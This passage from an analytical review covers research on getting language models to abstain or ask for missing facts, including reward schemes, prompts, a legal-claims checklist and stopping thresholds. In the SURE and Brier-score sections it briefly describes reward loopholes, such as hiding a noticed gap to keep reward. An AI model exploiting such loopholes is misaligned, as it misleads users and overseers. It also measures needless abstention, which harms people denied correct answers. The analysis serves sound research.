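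After this training, both models abstained on more than 99 percent of the gaps they detected. The format makes that figure easy to reach, because a model that has just labeled a question answerable is unlikely to mention a gap later. The overall abstention rate, which is more informative, was 88.5 percent for R1-Distill but only 72.4 percent for Qwen3. The trained Qwen3 detected 72.9 percent of gaps, about the same as the 72.8 percent that the untrained Qwen3 detected when instructed to check.

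The verdict block also increased abstention much more in R1-Distill than in Qwen3. With the fine-tuning stage and the length term but without the block, R1-Distill abstained on 61.1 percent of incomplete questions and Qwen3 on 69.2 percent. Adding the block raised the rate by 27 percentage points for R1-Distill and 3 for Qwen3.

The paper reports a mild decline in performance on complete questions. R1-Distill answered 92.4 percent of them, down from 100, and its correct rate fell from 91.8 to 86.8 percent. But the correct rate appears to exclude questions on which a model abstained. An intermediate version of Qwen3 answered 76.8 percent of complete questions and had a correct rate of 89.0 percent, which would be impossible if the rate covered all of them. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all complete questions that each model answered correctly.

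| Model and training | Abstains on incomplete questions | Answers complete questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill, plain reward | 52.7% | 89.8% |
| R1-Distill, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, before | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, plain reward | 63.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 88.4% |

By this calculation, Judge-Then-Solve lowered R1-Distill's score on complete questions by nearly 12 points and Qwen3's by about 9. If users asked 1,000 questions, 100 of them incomplete, Judge-Then-Solve would prevent about 36 unsupported answers from R1-Distill but lose 86 correct ones, compared with the plain reward. For Qwen3, it would prevent 9 unsupported answers and lose 60 correct ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer does far more harm than an unnecessary request for more information,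 but it would not be for most everyday uses.

The plain reward did not visibly harm performance on hard maths. With eight attempts at each of 450 competition problems, Qwen3 solved two more problems than before training and R1-Distill solved five more, too few to call an improvement. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so chance may also explain some of the smaller differences between methods.

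### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models keep writing long after they first mention that information is missing. On unanswerable questions, this mention came within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning trace. The people in their study took no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas the four models they later trained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones.

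Their reward, called SURE, therefore combines a score for the right outcome with a penalty for reasoning that continues after the gap has come up:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *acc* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *acc* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the trace, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A language model finds that sentence by judging the trace piece by piece. If it finds no such sentence in the first 1,000 tokens, the penalty is zero. The table shows the reward for four responses to an incomplete question.

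| Reasoning trace | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5, stops after 6 | Abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5, stops after 20 | Abstains | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap | Gives a dose | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5, stops after 20 | Gives a dose | 0.13 |

Like Judge-Then-Solve, SURE penalizes a response that notes missing information and answers anyway more than one that answers without noting it. This creates a loophole, because a model can answer and lose less reward by never mentioning the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues considered a related loophole, in which the model delays the first mention of the gap, but found no sign of it. The first mention stayed in about the same place in the three 4B models and moved earlier in the 8B model.

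They compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that also penalized every token beyond a set length. All three rewarded correct abstention, and about 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. The results below, in percent, are for the 4B models on *AbstentionBench*. "Subjective" covers questions that are subjective or have a false premise, and "other" covers the rest, including those with missing information.

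| Reward | Abstention recall, subjective | Abstention recall, other | Accuracy on answerable, subjective | Accuracy on answerable, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46 | 69 | 64 | 72 |
| Accuracy only | 73 | 85 | 56 | 69 |
| Accuracy and length | 73 | 84 | 57 | 64 |
| SURE | 61 | 77 | 66 | 72 |

The paper's title attributes the improvement in abstention to efficient reasoning, but here the reward that ignored length improved it most. The more likely cause is that all three rewards gave credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions. SURE's advantage is that it made the traces 44 percent shorter on average with little loss of accuracy on answerable questions, while the accuracy reward hardly shortened them. Across both benchmarks and all four models, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the accuracy reward and 9 with the length penalty.

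Two other results suggest that the training has larger drawbacks. On a set of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B trained with SURE abstained correctly on 83.4 percent of the unanswerable ones, up from 79.4 percent before training, but it also abstained on 18.4 percent of the answerable ones. The method of Liu and colleagues, which interrupts the reasoning when a probe detects a gap, did worse, abstaining correctly on 79.2 percent and needlessly on 33.3 percent. On grade-school maths, partly trained versions of the 4B models answered 92 to 95 percent of complete problems correctly, while the fully trained versions answered only 72 to 76 percent correctly. If the problems were the same, the later part of the training seriously harmed the models' performance. But the drop is so similar in all three models that the two sets of figures may come from different tests.

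### Rewarding an honest probability

Another approach lets the model answer but rewards it for stating how likely the answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a term based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, to the usual reward for correctness. In the simplest version, with equal weights, a model that states confidence *s* earns

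*c* − (*s* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest when *s* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². A model that gives a dose with a one-in-four chance of being right earns 0.06 on average if it states 25 percent, and −0.5 if it claims to be certain.

The paper raises the worry that a model could game the reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which makes the Brier penalty zero. In the simple version of the reward, this strategy earns 0, while an answer with a nonzero probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average if the model states *p* as its confidence. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest probability.

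A reply of "100 mg, 25 percent confident" still gives a dose, but it lets the owner or a program decide whether 25 percent is enough. Training a model to reply this way when evidence is missing would require a grader with access to the missing value. Developers could draw a weight at random for each question, hide it from the model and grade the reply against the correct dose for that weight. With four equally likely weights, the reward would push the model's stated confidence towards 25 percent. Ordinary training sets contain only complete questions, so high confidence is usually justified and the model gets no practice with a hidden weight.

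### Gaps that the training left out

None of these experiments shows convincingly that a model trained on one kind of gap learns to recognise others. The May 2026 study comes closest. Its models were trained mainly on incomplete maths problems, then tested on questions that also covered history, graduate-level science and medicine. But the study pools results across subjects, so good scores in maths could hide poor ones in medicine, and every test question had the same kind of gap, a missing premise.

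Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws, including false premises and subjective questions. However, they took the training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, so the models had already trained on each kind of flaw. The gains on false premises show that models can learn several kinds of abstention together, but they don't show that learning one kind leads to another.

Training a model to abstain in one kind of case may not teach it to abstain in others. In the image experiments, a model trained to decline only when the image was blank still answered more than 90% of the time when given the wrong image. Researchers could check for the same problem in text by training a model to abstain only when facts have been deleted, then testing it on the unsupported figures that Madiraju recommends for benchmarks.

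## Prompts, checklists and thresholds applied when answering

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can change the instructions it sends, make the model follow a fixed procedure before replying, or have a program withhold replies that fail a test.

### Instructions to abstain

The easiest measure to apply is a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every user's message. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that describes when a model should abstain and tested it on *AbstentionBench*. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. They consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

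The test favours the prompt, because the prompt described the kinds of flaw in the test questions. Real users will also send questions with flaws that the prompt's author didn't foresee. The result for precision is also uncertain, because the independent rerun of the benchmark found far more needless abstention than Kirichenko and colleagues did.

Some instructions to abstain have little effect. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, told 12 open reasoning models to answer only if they were confident and otherwise to say "I am not sure". Average abstention rose only from 9.0 to 10.1 percent on incomplete problems from UMWP, and fell from 6.8 to 5.4 percent on grade-school problems with one number deleted. By contrast, an instruction to check for missing information first roughly tripled abstention in the May 2026 study of reasoning models. The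 two studies used different questions, but the wording probably matters too, because an instruction about confidence doesn't direct the model to look for missing information.

### Unemployment claims with missing facts

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The official who decides a claim has to know why the job ended, but the claimant and employer often leave out information the law requires. A wrong denial deprives a person of income, and a wrong approval leaves them with a debt that the agency may later try to recover.

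In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on such decisions in April 2026. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave these Stanford researchers access to its staff training guides. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado law and withheld one to four critical facts from 56 percent of them. The correct response to an incomplete question was "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes and official guidance through a search step.

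The table shows the percentage of correct responses with a standard prompt and with stronger instructions. NotebookLM is Google's tool for answering questions about documents, and the researchers tested it only with the standard prompt.

| System | Complete, standard | Incomplete, standard | Complete, stronger | Incomplete, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
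| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | n/a | n/a |

With the standard prompt, the systems decided most of the incomplete cases. Sonnet classified the claimant as ineligible in 94 of 139, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. GPT 5.2 deferred more often when more facts were missing, and did so on 70 percent of the cases that lacked four. Sonnet and NotebookLM deferred on only 7 percent of the cases that lacked one fact.

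The standard prompt calls for a "clear determination" and doesn't mention the option to defer, so some of these failures may come from following it. Under the stronger instructions, the model must check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold, and assume nothing unstated. If critical information is missing, it must reply "Inconclusive" and name the facts it needs.

For GPT 5.2, this meant about 83 more correct deferrals and 19 fewer correct decisions on complete cases. Sonnet improved on both kinds of case but still decided more than half of the incomplete cases. The same text therefore made one model too cautious and left another too ready to decide, as the abstain instruction did in the experiments on incomplete records.

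Afane and colleagues then combined the stronger instructions with each of five established prompting techniques on GPT 5.2, such as step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. Deferral on incomplete cases fell from 90 percent to between 49 and 64 percent, while accuracy on complete cases rose from 68 percent to between 76 and 87 percent. When they also explicitly told the model to look for gaps, deferral on incomplete cases was 84 to 96 percent and accuracy on complete cases was 50 to 74 percent. None of the ten combinations reached 75 percent on both measures.

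### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues' own method is SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It makes the model establish whether the facts are sufficient before it considers the outcome. With *R* for the legal requirements and *F* for the stated facts, the gaps are

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*},

and the system decides only if *G* is empty.

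In one case in the paper, a claimant quit within a week of their employer cutting their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. The method would apply to this claim roughly as follows.

1. **List the requirements.** A search step copies the relevant passages word for word, and a first agent (a separate call to the model) turns them into a checklist. The cut must have been unreasonable, and the claimant must have objected and not accepted the new terms. To judge whether it was unreasonable, the official must consider economic conditions, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of job, and whether similar workers accepted it.
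2. **Match each item to a fact.** A second agent quotes a stated fact for each item or marks the item "unaddressed". The case gives the size of the cut and the employer's budget problems. It doesn't say whether colleagues had the same cut or whether the claimant objected.
3. **Review the gaps.** A third agent rechecks every mark and asks whether the stated facts reasonably imply the missing one, and whether the gap could change the outcome. Leaving within a week suggests that the claimant didn't accept the lower pay. Nothing in the case indicates what happened to colleagues.
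4. **Decide or defer.** Under the study's rules, a factor that the law requires officials to consider is a gap if the case doesn't mention it. The system should therefore reply "inconclusive" and recommend asking the employer who else had a pay cut.

The agents accept any stated fact that nothing else in the case contradicts, and they treat unstated facts as unknown, not false. If the claimant and employer disagree about a decisive fact, the agents count the disagreement as a gap.

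The formula alone would make the system defer too often. For example, if the claimant had accepted the lower pay in writing, a claim on this ground would fail whatever the employer paid colleagues, so the missing information about their pay wouldn't matter. The third agent's question about the outcome corrects for this, and is the same test as in the definition of sufficient evidence.

### What the checklist adds

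SPEC, using Sonnet 4.5, was right on 89 percent of both complete and incomplete cases. With the stronger instructions alone, the same model was right on 90 percent of complete cases and 44 percent of incomplete ones. The checklist doubled the rate of correct deferral and lowered accuracy on complete cases by one point.

The full system writes new instructions for each agent to suit each question. The researchers also tested simpler versions, including one that uses fixed instructions.

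| Version | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger instructions, no checklist | 90 | 44 |
| One agent does all three jobs | 83 | 75 |
| First and second agents merged | 85 | 73 |
| Second and third agents merged | 85 | 70 |
| Three agents, fixed instructions | 86 | 83 |
| Full SPEC | 89 | 89 |

Afane and colleagues conclude that the separate reviewer contributes most, because deferral fell furthest when they merged it with the second agent. But the three versions deferred on about 97, 101 and 104 of 139 cases (70, 73 and 75 percent), which is too close to rank them. A clearer result is that a single agent working through a checklist gained 31 of the 45 points on incomplete cases. An agency that can't afford several calls per claim could get much of the benefit from one.

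The researchers made the incomplete cases by withholding facts from complete ones. They acknowledge that real files are messier, with vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. The test may also suit the method unusually well, because both draw on the same official guides and a withheld fact is therefore likely to match an item on the checklist. In everyday use, such as a question about a dog's medicine, the user doesn't supply a guide to which facts matter.

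Another study found that adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of real claims, and Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in practice. It would be larger over the standard prompt, but smaller over GPT 5.2 with the stronger instructions. In the test, overall accuracy was 89 percent for SPEC and 80 percent for GPT 5.2. If 87 of 100 claims were incomplete, SPEC would handle about 89 correctly and GPT 5.2 about 87, roughly as many as a rule that deferred on every claim. SPEC's remaining advantage would be in the 13 complete claims, of which it would decide about 12 correctly and GPT 5.2 about 9.

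### Naming the missing fact, then looking for it

Without an official guide, a model has to work out which facts it needs. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found that a model's judgment about this can change from one run to the next. In one example, a model was asked how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour and given a text saying that the band's earnings rose to $43.1 million that year thanks to the tour. In one run, the model judged the text sufficient. In another, it judged the text insufficient because it doesn't say how much of the total came from the tour. The dataset labels the text sufficient, though the objection is reasonable.

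Their method, Identify-then-Verify, has three steps:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, says five times what information is missing, with some randomness so that the replies can differ.
2. Another program converts the replies into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It selects the reply with the highest average similarity to the others.
3. GPT-4o looks for the supposedly missing information in the text. If it finds the information, the text counts as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

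The table compares this method with two simpler ones. One asks GPT-4o directly whether the text is sufficient, using the prompt from Joren and colleagues' work on sufficient context. The other tells a model to answer the question or say "unanswerable". The figures are percentages of texts classified correctly.

| Dataset | Direct question | Answer or decline | Identify-then-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
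| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 64.9 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| BBC | 63.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Reddit | 59.5 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 69.0 | 57.6 |

The method helped most on the BBC and Reddit questions, which often call for an inference, and hardly at all on HotpotQA, where the model mainly has to find two stated facts. On the last two datasets it did much worse than the simpler methods. Jain and Garimella attribute this to different standards of sufficiency. In one FaithEval item, the question is what teachers are at high risk for, and the text describes occupational stress as a hazard of the job. The benchmark's makers labeled the text insufficient because they had deleted a sentence about burnout, but the checker accepted stress as an answer.

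Telling the checker to reject inferences and accept only explicit statements raised accuracy to 84.1 percent on SQuAD v2 and 90.2 percent on FaithEval. The FaithEval figure is weak evidence of better judgement, because the test used only that dataset's unanswerable questions, and a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The reported results for the strict version cover only these two datasets, so how much accuracy it loses on texts that support an answer through inference is unknown.

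Checking the text corrected up to 37 percent of the errors left by the first two steps. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-4o being a much stronger model than the one that proposed the gaps. The selection step can also discard a real gap. Suppose three of the five replies list a dog's weight as missing and two list the dosing frequency. If the checker then finds the weight in the text, it labels the text sufficient without checking for the frequency.

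### Stopping when the reasoning fills with doubt

Xie and colleagues monitor the reasoning trace, as the model writes it, for phrases that indicate missing information. To find these phrases, they gave four models 200 grade-school problems, first in full and then with only the final question. A classifier identified the word sequences that best separated the two sets of traces, and the researchers kept 102 that were about impossibility, speculation or insufficient information, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". They left out "wait" and "maybe", which are also common when nothing is missing.

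Two proposed stopping rules need only traces from complete problems to set a threshold. This helps in practice because nobody can list every way a user's question might be incomplete.

The first rule, Renewal, compares the number of phrases so far with the number to expect. If the average distance between phrases in normal traces is *μ* tokens, with standard deviation *σ*, and a new trace has *N* phrases after *t* tokens, then

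*Z* = (*N* − *t*/*μ*) / √(*tσ*²/*μ*³).

Suppose *μ* and *σ* are both 200. The expected count after 1,000 tokens is then 5 phrases. A trace with 12 phrases has a *Z* of 3.1, which is above the cutoff of about 2.6. That cutoff is for a rule that makes ten checks and should wrongly stop at most 5 percent of the time. The formula is approximate because phrases in a trace don't occur independently.

The second rule, Maxwise, divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens at every 250th token. The researchers record the highest value for each of 200 traces from complete problems, sort these values from lowest to highest, and use the 191st as the threshold. If a new complete problem is of the same kind, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of wrongly stopping is at most 10/201,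 or about 5 percent.

That guarantee fails when users' questions differ from the calibration problems, so the researchers tested both rules on other maths problems. The table gives averages for 12 open models, including DeepSeek's R1 distillations and Qwen3. Each cell gives the percentage of complete problems on which the rule wrongly stopped, then the percentage of incomplete problems on which it correctly stopped. GSM-MC is closest to the calibration problems, and the MiP and MMLU problems are harder.

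| Rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace is unusually long | 4.5 / 32.2 | 0.6 / 8.6 | 20.7 / 61.5 | 12.9 / 39.9 |
| Model is unsure of its answer | 4.8 / 44.9 | 1.3 / 15.3 | 19.4 / 55.5 | 2.6 / 15.3 |
| Renewal | 3.8 / 69.8 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 0.8 / 66.4 |
| Maxwise | 5.4 / 70.9 | 5.5 / 48.7 | 3.2 / 73.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |

On all four sets, the phrases were a better signal than length or uncertainty about the answer. They worked least well on UMWP, where many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Stopping also cut the tokens used on incomplete problems by 38 to 70 percent.

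A probe like the one Liu and colleagues used to interrupt reasoning caught more incomplete problems than Maxwise but transferred badly. In Qwen3-14B, it separated complete from incomplete grade-school problems almost perfectly, but it wrongly stopped on about 40 percent of the complete problems in both MiP and MMLU, compared with about 6 percent for Maxwise. A probe's accuracy on familiar questions therefore does not reliably predict how often it will interrupt sound reasoning elsewhere.

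On science questions, the two rules correctly stopped on only 25 to 32 percent of the incomplete questions. Some of these were still answerable after the cut, but probably too few to explain the drop. GPT-5.4 Pro reviewed 50 of the incomplete questions and classified 43 as unanswerable, and Maxwise correctly stopped on only 36 percent of those 43. The rules also can't detect a gap that the model never writes about, which was the more common failure in the May 2026 study.

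Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that stopping a model's reasoning doesn't by itself make it abstain. Xie and colleagues leave the next step to the developer, who could have the system say "I don't know" or ask the user for clarification.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer, so a single confidence threshold high enough to block nearly all answers to unanswerable questions also withholds many correct answers.

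Wagner therefore uses two scores. The system answers only if

answerability ≥ *τ*₁ and confidence ≥ *τ*₂,

where the answerability score comes from a classifier that reads the model's hidden state. Each kind of error has its own limit. The system may answer at most 15 percent of the unanswerable questions, and it may give at most 50 percent of the wrong answers that the model would have given to answerable ones.

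Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, checked the limits on a second and counted the surviving correct answers on a third. The check allows for luck by using an upper bound on each rate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second set. If the true rate were 7 percent, this would still happen about one time in 20 (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05), so the upper bound is 7 percent, which is within the limit of 15 percent. The system also gave 3 of 18 wrong answers, for an upper bound of 38 percent.

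All four rules in the table met both limits with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Rule | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 31% |
| Answerability threshold | 44% |
| Both thresholds | 75% |
| One threshold on a learned combination of the scores | 81% |

Combining answerability and confidence into one score keeps slightly more correct answers than setting a separate threshold for each, but it hides which of the two was too low. With separate thresholds, a system can ask for the missing fact when answerability is low and search for the answer when confidence is low.

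The percentages come from only 16 correct answers, so 31, 75 and 81 percent are 5, 12 and 13 answers. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions, the two-threshold rule met its limits 68 times and kept 59 percent of correct answers on average. In the main test, it met both limits for only two of the five models.

The limit on wrong answers is also generous. Llama answered 42 percent of the answerable questions correctly. Out of 100 such questions, the rule would keep about 32 of the 42 correct answers and could keep up to 29 of the 58 wrong ones without exceeding the limit.

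These results are for the SelfAware questions. For CREPE's Reddit questions, whose answerability is harder to detect, Wagner set a threshold to keep answers to questions with false premises below 15 percent. Four of the five models passed the check but answered only 9 to 25 percent of the sound questions.

### Challenging premises selectively

A threshold can also control when a model receives an instruction. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 CREPE questions with a false premise and 120 without one. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74 percent of the false premises but also 57 percent of the sound questions. It wrongly said, for example, that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance, challenging 76 percent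 of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound questions.

The instruction made the models object much more often but no better at identifying which questions deserved an objection. Wagner then used a probe on the hidden state to choose the 35 percent of questions that looked most suspect and gave the instruction only for those.

| When Llama-3.1-8B gets the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
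|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| For a random 35 percent of questions | 26% | 20% |
| For the 35 percent chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% |

With equal numbers of questions with and without false premises, the probe raised the share of challenges that were justified from 56 to 75 percent. The ratio of justified to unjustified challenges rose from 1.3:1 to 3:1, which is not the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. In CREPE, where one question in four has a false premise, half of the challenges would be unjustified even with the probe, compared with 70 percent if the model always got the instruction.

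A model can be right to challenge a false premise and still give a wrong correction. Wagner used an automatic check to compare Llama's explicit challenges to false premises with corrections written by CREPE's annotators, and it confirmed only 53 percent of the challenges. The check misses some correct paraphrases, but other unconfirmed replies replaced the user's false belief with another false belief.
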